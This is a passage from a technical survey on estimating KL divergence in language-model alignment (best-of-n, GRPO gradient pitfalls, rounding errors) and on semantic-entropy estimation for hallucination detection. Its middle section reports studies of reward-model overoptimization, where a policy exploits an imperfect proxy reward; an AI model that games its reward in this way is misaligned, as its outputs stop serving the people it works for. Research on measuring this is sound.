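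Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their example has two equally likely outputs, one of which has the higher reward. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. For n = 10, this is almost exactly the policy with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001 from the earlier example. The true divergence is 0.685 nats, but the formula gives 1.40. For n = 100, the true value is 0.69 and the formula gives 3.6. The formula grows without limit as n increases, although the true divergence in this example can never exceed log 2.

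*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a second proof that also covers outputs with equal rewards. It relies on the data processing inequality, which states that applying the same operation to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them. The formula gives the exact divergence between the distributions of u. When an output has substantial probability, many values of u map to it, and converting u into an output discards the differences between them. If the rewards vary continuously and each belongs to a single output, the conversion loses no information and the formula is exact for the outputs too.

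Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two draws from the reference model are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the error is at most 0.02 nats for n = 100, but the bound rises to 2 nats for n = 1,000, which is a weak guarantee. For large n, the error depends mainly on ε, the reference model's probability of producing the highest-reward output. Once n is much larger than 1/ε, best-of-n nearly always returns that output, so the true divergence levels off near log(1/ε) while the formula keeps rising.

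They propose an estimator that uses only n and the reference's probability of the selected output, which the developer can compute. With ε now standing for that probability, and s = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ for the chance that the output appears at least once in n draws, the estimator is

(1 − s) × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + s × log(s/ε)

When nε is small, this estimate is close to the usual formula, and when nε is large, it approaches log(1/ε). For two equally likely outputs and n = 100, it gives the correct 0.69 nats. It never exceeds the usual formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that its average is never below the true divergence, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests were consistent with this. The estimate can vary a lot if a rare output with a high reward appears in some sets of n draws and not in others.

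They also tried hand-picked prompts on Gemma 9B, a Google language model. For prompts with few plausible answers, such as a question about the capital of France, the usual formula clearly overestimated the KL even when n was about 20. Averaging over more prompts wouldn't reduce this error, because the formula doesn't depend on the sampled outputs.

### Reward plotted against KL

Researchers often compare alignment methods by plotting reward, or the rate at which outputs beat the reference's, against KL divergence. Overstating the divergence moves the points for best-of-n too far to the right. In the two-output example, the win rate approaches 75% and the true divergence approaches 0.69 nats as n grows. The formula's value keeps increasing, so a plot based on it would show the policy moving further from the reference without any gain, even though the policy has almost stopped changing. Beirami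 and colleagues conclude that published curves for best-of-n are conservative, since the true trade-off is at least as good.

The best-known curves of this kind come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to know how far a developer can optimize an imperfect reward model before the results get worse. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons between outputs that the gold model had labelled. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward, which rose at first and later fell, a pattern known as overoptimization.

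With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold reward:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data, and the reward fell off less with larger proxies. For best-of-n, the reward peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats by the formula), and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (10 nats).

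The peak doesn't depend on the KL formula, because the true divergence also rises with n. Correcting the horizontal axis would move the points closer together without changing their order, but the fitted coefficients could change. If a fifth of the prompts have just two equally likely answers and the rest have very many, the formula overstates the average divergence by 0.14 nats at n = 10 and by about 1 nat at n = 1,000, which stretches the right-hand side of the plot most.

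The distortion in these experiments was probably smaller. Gao and colleagues print the selected answers for only one question, a riddle about something full of holes that holds water. The answer selected at n = 10 was "A sponge", which the reference may well produce often. At n = 30,000 it was a long sentence about potholes and passing vehicles. The reference probably produces a sentence that specific far less than once in 30,000 samples, and the formula is accurate for answers that rare. Prompts with short answers could still be a problem if the proxy also favours a short answer at large n.

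Gao and colleagues also found reinforcement learning "far less KL-efficient" than best-of-n, because it moved the policy much further from the reference for the same gold reward. A better estimate for best-of-n could only widen this difference. They warn against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimize, even when it is measured accurately. A policy can drift from the reference without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

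*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement learning curve to methods without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, though a quadratic in d did about as well. Mroueh showed that the early rise in proportion to d is the steepest any method can achieve if the reference's rewards have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports a case where KL was a poor guide to overoptimization, and a better estimate of it would not explain the difference between models. With an objective that rewards varied outputs instead of closeness to the reference, a model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters did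 not immediately collapse at similar divergences.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also accounted for the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller, so the developer should let the permitted divergence grow only as fast as that logarithm. They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, the square root of the logarithm explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

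Aouad and colleagues still use log n − (n − 1)/n as the conventional measure of optimization, with n up to 8,192. Their main result doesn't depend on this formula, because they found each peak by trying different values of n and then related the peaks to the number of comparisons. A developer who applied their advice using the formula could stop too early on prompts with few possible answers, where the true divergence is lower than the formula gives. Aouad and colleagues also tested an idealized form of reinforcement learning by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt by reward. The KL divergence they calculated is exact for those responses but can't exceed log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, however far the ideal policy would move. Recent theoretical work is more cautious about the best-of-n formula, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it only as an upper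 bound.

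## The gradient of an estimated KL penalty

A KL penalty affects training only through its gradient, the derivatives that determine how each training step changes the model's parameters. Many libraries include an estimate of the KL divergence in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and differentiate it automatically. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos show that this usually gives the wrong gradient, even if the estimate is unbiased. The policy generates the outputs, so changing the parameters also changes which outputs appear, and differentiating the estimate misses this effect.

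### The two parts of the gradient

Let g(y) be the estimate from one output y, such as k1. Its average is Σ π(y) g(y), where π is the policy. The parameters affect both factors, so the product rule gives

∇ Σ π(y) g(y) = E[∇g(y)] + E[g(y) ∇log π(y)]

The gradient of the expected KL estimate has two parts. The first comes from the change in the estimate's value for a given output, and the second comes from the change in how often the policy produces each output. Software that differentiates a loss treats the sampled outputs as fixed data, so it computes only the first part.

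The developer can instead subtract the estimate from the reward. Reinforcement learning treats the reward as a plain number and makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, so it computes only the second part. Early RLHF systems put k1 in the reward, according to Shah and colleagues. Putting the penalty in the loss became common with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a DeepSeek algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one relative to the group. GRPO normally uses k3.

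For a single token, the results follow in a few lines. The reference is fixed, so the derivative of k1 is ∇log π. Its average is Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. In the loss, k1 therefore adds noise and no penalty. Since the first part is zero, the second part is the whole gradient, and k1 in the reward is correct:

∇D(π‖ref) = E[log(π/ref) ∇log π]

The derivative of k2 is the same expression, log(π/ref) ∇log π. k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence, but using it in the loss gives the right gradient.

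The derivative of k3 is (1 − r) ∇log π, where r is again the reference's probability divided by the policy's. The first term, ∇log π, averages to zero. The remaining term, −r ∇log π, averages to −Σ ref ∇log π, which is the gradient of D(ref‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction.

The table applies these results to the earlier yes/no models, where the policy answers "yes" 75% of the time and the reference 50%. The derivative is with respect to the policy's log-odds of "yes". A positive value moves the policy back toward the reference. The correct value is 0.206 nats.

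| Formula | Average gradient in the loss | Average gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.206 |
| k2 | 0.206 | −0.030 |
| k3 | 0.250 | −0.044 |

Using k3 in the reward pushes this policy further from the reference. k3 is positive whether an output has become more or less likely, and it is higher for "no" (0.31), whose probability has halved, than for "yes" (0.07). Subtracting it from the reward therefore makes "no" even less likely. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss adds the two parts of the gradient and gives the correct value, 0.206.

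When k3 is used in the loss, its expected gradient comes entirely from the term r − 1, which Schulman added only to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by a coefficient therefore scales the expected gradient by the same factor. In the example with outputs A and B, a coefficient of 0.014 made the KL estimate exact, but in the loss it would reduce the penalty's expected gradient to 1.4% of its original size.

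### More samples do not help

This error does not shrink as the number of samples grows. With a million samples, k3 in the loss would give almost exactly 0.250 in the yes/no example, and k1 almost exactly zero.

Tang and Munos confirmed this on artificial distributions over 100 outcomes, repeating each experiment 100 times. As they increased the number of samples, the error of the correct gradient kept falling, while the errors from using k1 or k3 in the loss levelled off. They then trained a policy to maximize a reward minus the KL penalty, with 4, 16 or 64 samples per step. More samples brought the policy closer to the optimum when they used the correct gradient, but with k3 in the loss, the policy converged to the optimum of a different objective, in which the penalty is D(ref‖π).

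The difference between the two objectives depends on β. Suppose the reference gives a right and a wrong answer equally often, and the right one earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. With β = 1, the best policy answers correctly 73% of the time under the intended penalty and 71% under the opposite one. With β = 0.1, the figures are 99.995% and 95.2%, so the wrong answer is about a thousand times more common under the opposite penalty. This is because the odds of an answer grow exponentially with its reward under the intended penalty, while the opposite penalty, D(ref‖π), becomes infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to an answer that the reference gives.

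Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, using 4 samples per gradient. With β = 0.001, putting k3 in the loss and using the correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same KL divergence. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the direction hardly mattered. Putting k1 in the loss moved the policy further for the same reward, as expected, since that term does not restrain the policy.

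They also trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model by minimizing the KL divergence between them. The two models started far apart, and here the choice mattered. The divergence fell steadily with the correct per-token gradient but fell little with k3 in the loss.

### Stability and performance

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both positions on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with β between 0.05 and 1. They trained on the same mathematics problems, sampled five responses per prompt from the current policy, and compared each response's reward with the average reward of the other four.

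| Setting | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable for some β on Qwen and for all but one on Llama |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse for every β |
| k3 in the loss | Opposite direction | Stable |

Both stable settings produced usable models, but k1 in the reward did better on every test. With β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the advantage was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on the science questions (3.65%), so the experiment doesn't show that a correct gradient helps mainly outside the training domain.

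The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient's direction, because the two settings restrain the policy by different amounts at the same β. In the example with A and B, the average pull of k3 in the loss is 72 times the correct one. Performance fell as β rose, so some of k1's advantage could come from a weaker penalty. Shah and colleagues measured the models' entropy and their divergence from the reference, but neither explained the difference.

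A smaller experiment allows a closer comparison. Qwen was trained for 150 steps with β = 0.1 and the estimate in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient for k1 and k3. Both versions performed better than k3 in the loss alone, and k3 in both places performed best outside mathematics. The problem with using k3 in the loss alone is therefore the missing part of the gradient, not the k3 formula.

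All these tests measured accuracy on tasks with checkable answers. In another test, on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training with no penalty worked best. For alignment, the penalty also has to keep the policy from exploiting an imperfect reward model, and these experiments didn't test that.

k3 in the loss is still common. *expo* (2026) adopts it as "the unbiased K3 estimator", which is true of its value but not of its gradient. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports that nearly every GRPO implementation makes this mistake. A better estimator applied afterwards could correct a reported KL divergence in such a study, but the model would still have trained under a different penalty from the stated one.

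Some implementations introduce another error by limiting the log-ratio to a fixed range before computing k3, to avoid numerical overflow. Outside that range the derivative is zero, so the penalty stops acting on the tokens that have drifted furthest. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) identifies this as a leading sign of imminent collapse. It replaces the cut-off with a straight line of matching slope, so the penalty still has a limited effect on those tokens.

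### Later tokens and the choice of placement

The results so far concern one token. In a longer output, each token also affects the context for later tokens. Differentiating each token's KL separately ignores this effect, even if every per-token gradient is correct.

In an earlier example, the yes/no models generated a second token, with identical distributions after "yes" and a divergence of 1 bit after "no". The gradient for the first token alone is 0.206 nats. But a policy that returns to saying "no" more often also more often reaches the context where the models disagree. This effect contributes −0.130 nats, so the full gradient is 0.076 nats. The per-token penalty omits this effect, which makes its gradient almost three times too large.

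To account for the effect, each token's weight in the gradient must include its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. Putting k1 in the reward does this if the algorithm credits each token with the total penalty that follows. In Tang and Munos's 70-billion-parameter imitation experiment, including later tokens reduced the divergence faster than the best per-token method did.

With GRPO, however, moving k1 to the reward can cause a different problem. Standard GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If every response in a group is correct, the rewards are equal and should have no effect. Once the developer subtracts a KL estimate, the rewards differ only because of that estimate, and the division scales those differences up to a standard size however small β is. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* reports that training collapsed with this arrangement on all three Qwen3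 models tested (1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters). Shah and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiments because their algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The advice in *What Broke & Why* to put the KL term in the reward is therefore safe only if the developer also checks how the algorithm scales rewards.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* instead normalizes the task reward before subtracting the sum of the current and later log-ratios. The largest model trained this way solved 64% of AIME 2024 competition problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 51% when trained with a per-token penalty in the loss. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the per-token penalty did better, with 47% solved compared with 41%.

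Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, argue against including later tokens when a model reasons at length. The full gradient penalizes an early token for every divergence that follows, which can add up over thousands of tokens. On seven question-answering sets that require a search engine, an existing method with a whole-output penalty averaged 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO with a per-token penalty. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the penalty alone. Still, a gradient that is correct for the stated objective doesn't necessarily give the best results on a task.

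### Samples from an older policy

When a training system reuses outputs from an older policy, as PPO does, none of the settings that Shah and colleagues tested gives the correct gradient.

Suppose the yes/no outputs came from an older policy that said "yes" half the time, while the current policy says it 75% of the time. The correct gradient is still 0.206 nats. Without reweighting, the gradient averages 0.311 with k2 in the loss, 0.417 with k3 and −0.25 with k1. The k1 gradient is negative because lowering k1 makes the sampled outputs less likely, which pushes the current policy away from the older one. Shah and colleagues found that the instabilities from k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward became worse with older outputs.

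*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its open model of December 2025, corrects this by multiplying k3 by an importance weight:

(π/π_old) × (r − 1 − log r)

Here π_old is the policy that generated the token. The weight compensates for outputs that the older policy produced too often or too rarely. It also depends on the current parameters, so differentiating the product supplies the missing second part of the gradient. After cancellation, the gradient for each token is

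(π/π_old) × log(π/ref) × ∇log π

For a given context, the corrected gradient averages to exactly the right per-token value, which is 0.206 in the example. The correction matters even when the outputs are sampled from the current policy, because the weight then equals 1 but its derivative isn't zero.

The correction also reduces the gradient's weight on tokens that are rare under the policy. When the policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference does, the uncorrected k3 gradient puts a very large weight on raising that probability, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes as a source of noisy updates and unstable training. For output B in the earlier example, the correction reduces the size of the factor multiplying ∇log π from 499 to 6.2.

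Two errors remain. The contexts still come from the older policy, and the gradient still omits each token's effect on later ones. Weighting whole outputs would address the first error, but such weights vary enormously for long outputs. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty or none worked better in some domains, such as mathematics.

An imperfect penalty can still help when training runs generation and updates in parallel. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic game, using outputs generated up to 20 updates earlier. Training was unstable without a penalty, but using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized it.

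### Top-k and auxiliary-token KL

The full-vocabulary sum also has an exact per-token gradient, but it requires storing at least 130,000 probabilities at every position. Two methods from 2026 keep only part of the distribution.

Zhang and Ba sum exactly over the k most probable tokens and draw one random token to represent the rest. Differentiating this estimate directly leaves an error in the gradient, because the total probability of the top k tokens can change. Zhang and Ba add a term whose value is zero but whose derivative cancels the error, so both the value and the gradient are unbiased for any k.

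On the search tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, average accuracy was 34.8% with k3 in the loss, 36.4% with top-k reverse KL and 42.3% with top-k forward KL, both with k = 32. Dropping the random token, which makes the estimate biased, gave 42.2%. The direction of the KL mattered far more than this bias. But *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* found reverse KL better on mathematics, so neither direction is best in general.

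In all these runs, Zhang and Ba measured the policy's divergence from a moving average of its own recent weights. This kind of penalty limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually drift from the original model.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes drawing one or more auxiliary tokens at each position from the distribution that generated the output, then averaging their log-ratios. The system doesn't continue the text from these tokens, so they add little computation. The divergence runs from the policy that generated the text to the one in training. Because the auxiliary tokens come from a fixed distribution, differentiating the estimate gives the right gradient.

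The extra tokens must be independent of the output. The method subtracts the gradient of an extra token's log-probability from that of the generated token, so reusing the generated token would cancel the update. A variant that squares a quantity containing the KL estimate requires at least two draws, because multiplying an estimate by its own derivative introduces a bias. Zhang also analyses a top-k version that merges all other tokens into one category. It underestimates the divergence by the probability of that category times the divergence within it. If the merged tokens have a total probability of 2% and the divergence within the category is 1 nat, the underestimate is 0.02 nats. Zhang proves these properties but leaves large-scale experiments to future work.

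### Rounding errors when the models are nearly equal

At the start of training, the policy and the reference are almost identical, and rounding can erase the difference between them. *On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions* (Amos, 2026) examines standard divergence formulas in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits.

If two log-probabilities near −1 differ by 10⁻⁸, both round to the same number, and k1, k2 and k3 are all zero. Even when the log-ratio is an accurate 10⁻⁸, r rounds to exactly 1, so the gradient of k3 vanishes. The full sum over the vocabulary is also unreliable, because its positive and negative terms nearly cancel and leave a remainder smaller than their rounding errors. Jensen–Shannon divergence has similar problems. For two almost equally likely outcomes, the computed entropy is correctly close to log 2, but its small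 gradient rounds to zero.

Amos avoids most of these errors by subtracting the models' raw scores before converting them to log-probabilities, and by using a series expansion for k3. The new formulas for full-vocabulary sums can overflow when the distributions are far apart, so a library would need to switch between methods. Subtracting the raw scores also loses some differences, which no later formula can recover.

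The practical effect is uncertain because Amos tested the arithmetic and not its effect on training. Amos notes that the gradient of the reward may outweigh that of the penalty when the models are nearly equal. A log-ratio of 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a k3 value of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ nats, far too small to affect a reported divergence of several nats. However, Adam, a common optimizer, rescales gradients and can amplify very small ones. In an experiment by Barron and colleagues that Amos describes, this amplification moved a student model away from an initially identical teacher. The errors were larger in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores a log-probability near −10 only to the nearest sixteenth of a nat.

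## Semantic entropy from a handful of answers

Semantic entropy depends on the probabilities of meanings, which researchers have to estimate from a few answers, usually ten per question.

### From answers to entropy

Two answers belong to the same group only if each entails the other. "Paris, in northern France" entails "Paris", but not the reverse, so these two answers go in different groups. A language model or a smaller classifier checks for entailment.

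The discrete version, based on group sizes, and the standard version, based on string probabilities, give similar results. McCabe and colleagues computed both sets of group probabilities for five models on four datasets, and the average KL divergence between them was never above 0.018. Both versions underestimate the entropy to a similar degree.

The discrete version is the plug-in estimator applied to very few answers, where it does worst. Samples this small can miss meanings even when there are only a few to find. Suppose a model's answers can have five meanings, with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. Ten answers will then miss one of the five on average.

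Errors in grouping can push the estimate up instead. McCabe and colleagues' classifier agreed with a human annotator on 89% of pairs for questions where all the answers had the same meaning, and on 85% for other questions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reports that the original code for semantic entropy occasionally put identical strings into different groups. Splitting one meaning into two raises the entropy, and drawing more answers doesn't fix the classifier's mistakes. Corrections for small samples can even magnify the error, because they count a wrongly separated answer as evidence of further unseen meanings. If ten answers all mean the same but the classifier separates one of them, the plug-in estimate is 0.33 nats and the Chao–Shen estimate is 0.53, although the true value could be zero.

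### Adjusting for unseen meanings

McCabe and colleagues correct the entropy by estimating how many meanings a model could give, which they count in two ways. The first count is the number of observed meanings divided by the Good–Turing estimate of coverage. The second, a spectral count, comes from the eigenvalues of a graph that links answers by how strongly they entail each other according to the classifier. It need not be a whole number, so two loosely related answers can count as between one and two meanings. The hybrid estimator divides the number of observed meanings by the larger count and uses the result as the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula.

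They tested it on models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets have questions with a single correct answer, and the other two, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and a small set written for the study, allow several. The true entropy is unknown, so they compared each ten-answer estimate with the standard semantic entropy from 100 answers. The hybrid had the lowest mean squared error in all twenty combinations of model and dataset. The table shows the results for Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3.

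| Dataset | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Questions with many correct answers | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0.69 |

On BioASQ, the typical error (the square root of these figures) fell from 1.34 to 0.83. That is still large, given that the plug-in estimate can't exceed 2.30.

The 100-answer reference is itself a plug-in estimate, so it also misses rare meanings. McCabe and colleagues defend it by showing that each further batch of ten answers adds little information well before the hundredth answer, but an estimate can be gaining little per batch and still be far too low. With 100 equally likely meanings, the last ten of 100 answers raise the plug-in estimate by only about 0.06 nats and leave it 0.57 nats too low. The reported errors are therefore probably too small on questions with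 many possible answers. The hybrid is probably still more accurate than the plug-in estimate, because both usually fall below the reference and the plug-in estimate falls further.

The count of meanings requires a stronger assumption, that the unseen meanings are on average as probable as the observed ones. In the earlier ten-answer table, with counts 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the estimated coverage is 0.6, so the Good–Turing count is 6/0.6, or ten meanings. If each unseen meaning instead had a probability of 0.01, there would be 40 of them and 46 meanings in all. McCabe and colleagues define coverage as the share of possible meanings that the sample contains, while the Good–Turing formula estimates the total probability of those meanings, which equals that share only under this assumption.

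The assumption often has no effect on the entropy estimate. Dividing the six observed meanings by ten gives the same coverage of 0.6, so the hybrid and Chao–Shen estimates are both 2.18 nats. The two estimates differ only when the spectral count is larger or when no two answers match. If ten answers split evenly between two meanings and the spectral count is three, the hybrid assumes a coverage of two thirds and raises the entropy from 0.69 to 0.75 nats.

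When all ten answers differ, the Good–Turing count is undefined and the hybrid uses the spectral count alone. That count can't exceed the number of answers, so the estimator makes no allowance for unseen meanings when they are most likely. The entropy estimate is about 3.5 nats if the spectral count is near ten. A sample with one matching pair and eight singletons gives a higher estimate, 3.81 nats, although its answers agree more.

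The hybrid estimate can also be too high. For three questions, Gemma-3 gave a second meaning so rarely that the reference entropy was below 0.05, but that meaning happened to appear among the first ten answers. The hybrid estimate was then at least about ten times the reference.

### A prior on the number of meanings

Ciosek and colleagues use a Bayesian estimator that, like NSB, builds on Dirichlet priors. They don't know the number of possible meanings, K, so they use 200 training questions to learn how often each value of K occurs, then average the entropy estimate over the values that remain possible.

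They also use the strings' probabilities to set a lower bound on the probability of each meaning, which the standard estimator doesn't do. A meaning must be at least as probable as all the distinct sampled strings that express it combined, so their estimator discards every distribution that violates this bound. If the only sampled answer has a probability of 0.9 and ten meanings are possible, the entropy can't be higher than 0.54 nats. The plug-in estimate from one answer is always zero, so it can't distinguish between questions.

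The Bayesian calculation also gives a variance for each question's entropy. The researcher can keep sampling answers to a question until this variance is low enough, so more of the sampling budget goes to questions where the entropy is uncertain.

Ciosek and colleagues tested three models on four question-answering datasets, with 800 test questions for each combination. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. On average, their estimator matched the AUROC of existing semantic entropy estimators with 41% fewer generated answers. The table shows results for Llama 2 on TriviaQA with a fixed number of answers per question.

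| Answers per question | Plug-in | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.688 |
| 2 | 0.670 | 0.737 |
| 3 | 0.706 | not compared here |
| 5 | 0.734 | 0.763 |

The advantage shrinks as the number of answers grows, and part of it comes from the string probabilities, which the plug-in estimate ignores. AUROC doesn't measure how close an estimate is to the true entropy, so the 41% saving applies to detecting wrong answers and not necessarily to measuring uncertainty. The training questions came from the same datasets as the test questions, so the learned prior might fit other kinds of question less well.

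### Ranking questions and measuring their entropy

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an estimator that was too low by the same amount for every question would detect wrong answers just as well as an unbiased one. The actual bias is larger for questions whose answers have more distinct meanings, but this mostly compresses the high scores without reordering them.

McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven scores by AUROC across five models and three datasets, and their detection results fit this account. The table gives 95% intervals for the ranks of the most relevant scores.

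| Score | Information used | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral count | Strength of entailment between answers | 1–3 |
| Hybrid count | Group sizes and strength of entailment | 1–4 |
| Hybrid entropy | Group sizes and strength of entailment | 4–5 |
| Plug-in entropy, Chao–Shen, Good–Turing count | Group sizes | 7–11 |
| Standard semantic entropy | Groups and string probabilities | 7–11 |

The Chao–Shen estimator reduced the error of the entropy estimates but did not clearly improve detection. The scores that detected better also use the strength of entailment, which can distinguish between questions whose answers form groups of the same sizes. The hybrid's success is therefore weak evidence that correcting the bias improves detection.

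*Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example in which accuracy and detection do not improve together. Its estimator, SHADE, blends a Good–Turing count with a different spectral count, and weights the spectral count more heavily when coverage is low. With five answers per question, SHADE's average error in the number of meanings was 2.86, compared with 4.18 for simply counting the observed groups. With ten answers, the errors were 3.01 and 3.65. The reference was again a sample of 100 answers.

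With five answers per question, SHADE also detected wrong answers better than plug-in entropy, with an average AUROC of 0.694 against 0.671. With ten answers, plug-in entropy did better, at 0.705 against 0.694. These differences are hard to interpret because the same table lists a separate score of 0.649 for discrete semantic entropy, which has the same formula as plug-in entropy.

A biased estimator can also rank two questions by entropy in the wrong order. Suppose a model gives one answer to the first question half the time and otherwise picks from 100 equally likely alternatives. For the second question, it has eight equally likely answers. The true entropies are 3.00 and 2.08 nats, but plug-in estimates from ten answers average 1.46 and 1.66. Correcting the order might not help detect wrong answers, because the most common answer to the first question could well be right, whereas each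 answer to the second has only a one-in-eight chance of appearing.

No entropy estimator can detect an error that the model repeats every time. Entropy can also be high when every answer is correct, for example when a model names a different real Beethoven composition each time.

The size of the bias matters more when a researcher uses a fixed threshold. For example, a system might decline to answer when the estimated entropy exceeds 1.5 nats. For a question with ten equally likely answers, the plug-in estimate averages 1.77 nats from ten samples and 1.35 from five. Halving the number of samples would make the system answer many questions that it used to decline. A developer can avoid this by choosing the threshold on labelled questions, with the same number of samples and the same grouping method that the system will use, so that the threshold accounts for the bias.

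Comparisons between models have no such remedy, because the plug-in estimate usually shrinks the gap between their entropies. A better estimator could change the reported gap considerably.

### Entropy along a chain of reasoning

Some researchers compare entropies within a single response. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, asked whether a model's uncertainty falls steadily as it reasons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one solution to each of 300 school arithmetic problems. After each step of a solution, Zhao sampled five completions and computed the plug-in entropy of their final numbers. A solution counted as monotone if the entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

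Of the 221 monotone chains, 68.8% reached the right answer, compared with 46.8% of the other 79. The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness. Monotone chains were also more accurate in larger tests, by 11.5 percentage points on the full set of 1,319 arithmetic problems and by 33.3 points on 500 harder mathematics problems.

Bias is a concern with only five completions per step. Zhao reported that the Miller–Madow correction would not change the classification, because the smallest rise in the 79 non-monotone chains was 0.12 nats. This reasoning leaves out the 221 monotone chains. One of them could become non-monotone if its plug-in entropy fell at some step while the number of distinct answers increased, because the correction grows with that number.

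Five answers can split into groups in only seven ways, so it is possible to check every case.

| Group sizes | Plug-in (nats) | Miller–Madow (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| 3, 2 | 0.673 | 0.773 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.950 | 1.150 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.055 | 1.255 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.332 | 1.632 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.609 | 2.009 |

Both columns rank the seven cases in the same order, so the correction can't change how any chain is classified when every step has five usable answers.

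The correction can change the order of the steps' entropies if the number of usable answers varies. Zhao discarded completions without a recognizable number and kept any step with at least two usable answers. If a step with groups of 2, 2 and 1 answers is followed by one with groups of 2, 1 and 1, the plug-in entropy falls from 1.055 to 1.040 nats, but the corrected entropy rises from 1.255 to 1.290. Some steps may have had fewer than five usable answers, because a rise of 0.12 nats is impossible between two steps with five each.

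Random variation is a larger problem than bias here. Suppose a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% at two successive steps. The true entropy is the same at both steps, but the estimate from five completions per step will rise about a third of the time. When Zhao varied the number of completions, the share of monotone chains fell from 84% with three to 74% with five and 70% with ten, although the last figure covers only 212 problems. Many chains that look monotone with few completions would probably not look monotone with more.

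The link with correctness is more robust than the classification of individual chains. The accuracy gap was 21 to 23 points for all three numbers of completions, but 5 to 14 points in three runs with other random seeds. A better entropy estimator is unlikely to overturn the link, but the share of chains that count as monotone depends on the sample size.

### Agreement as a training reward

Developers can also train a model to give more consistent answers. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced EMPO, a training method that needs no correct answers. EMPO samples 7 responses to each mathematics problem, or 12 to each question in other subjects, and groups them by meaning. The reward for each response is the fraction of all the sampled responses that fall in its group. Training with EMPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics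 tests from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO, which used the correct answers.

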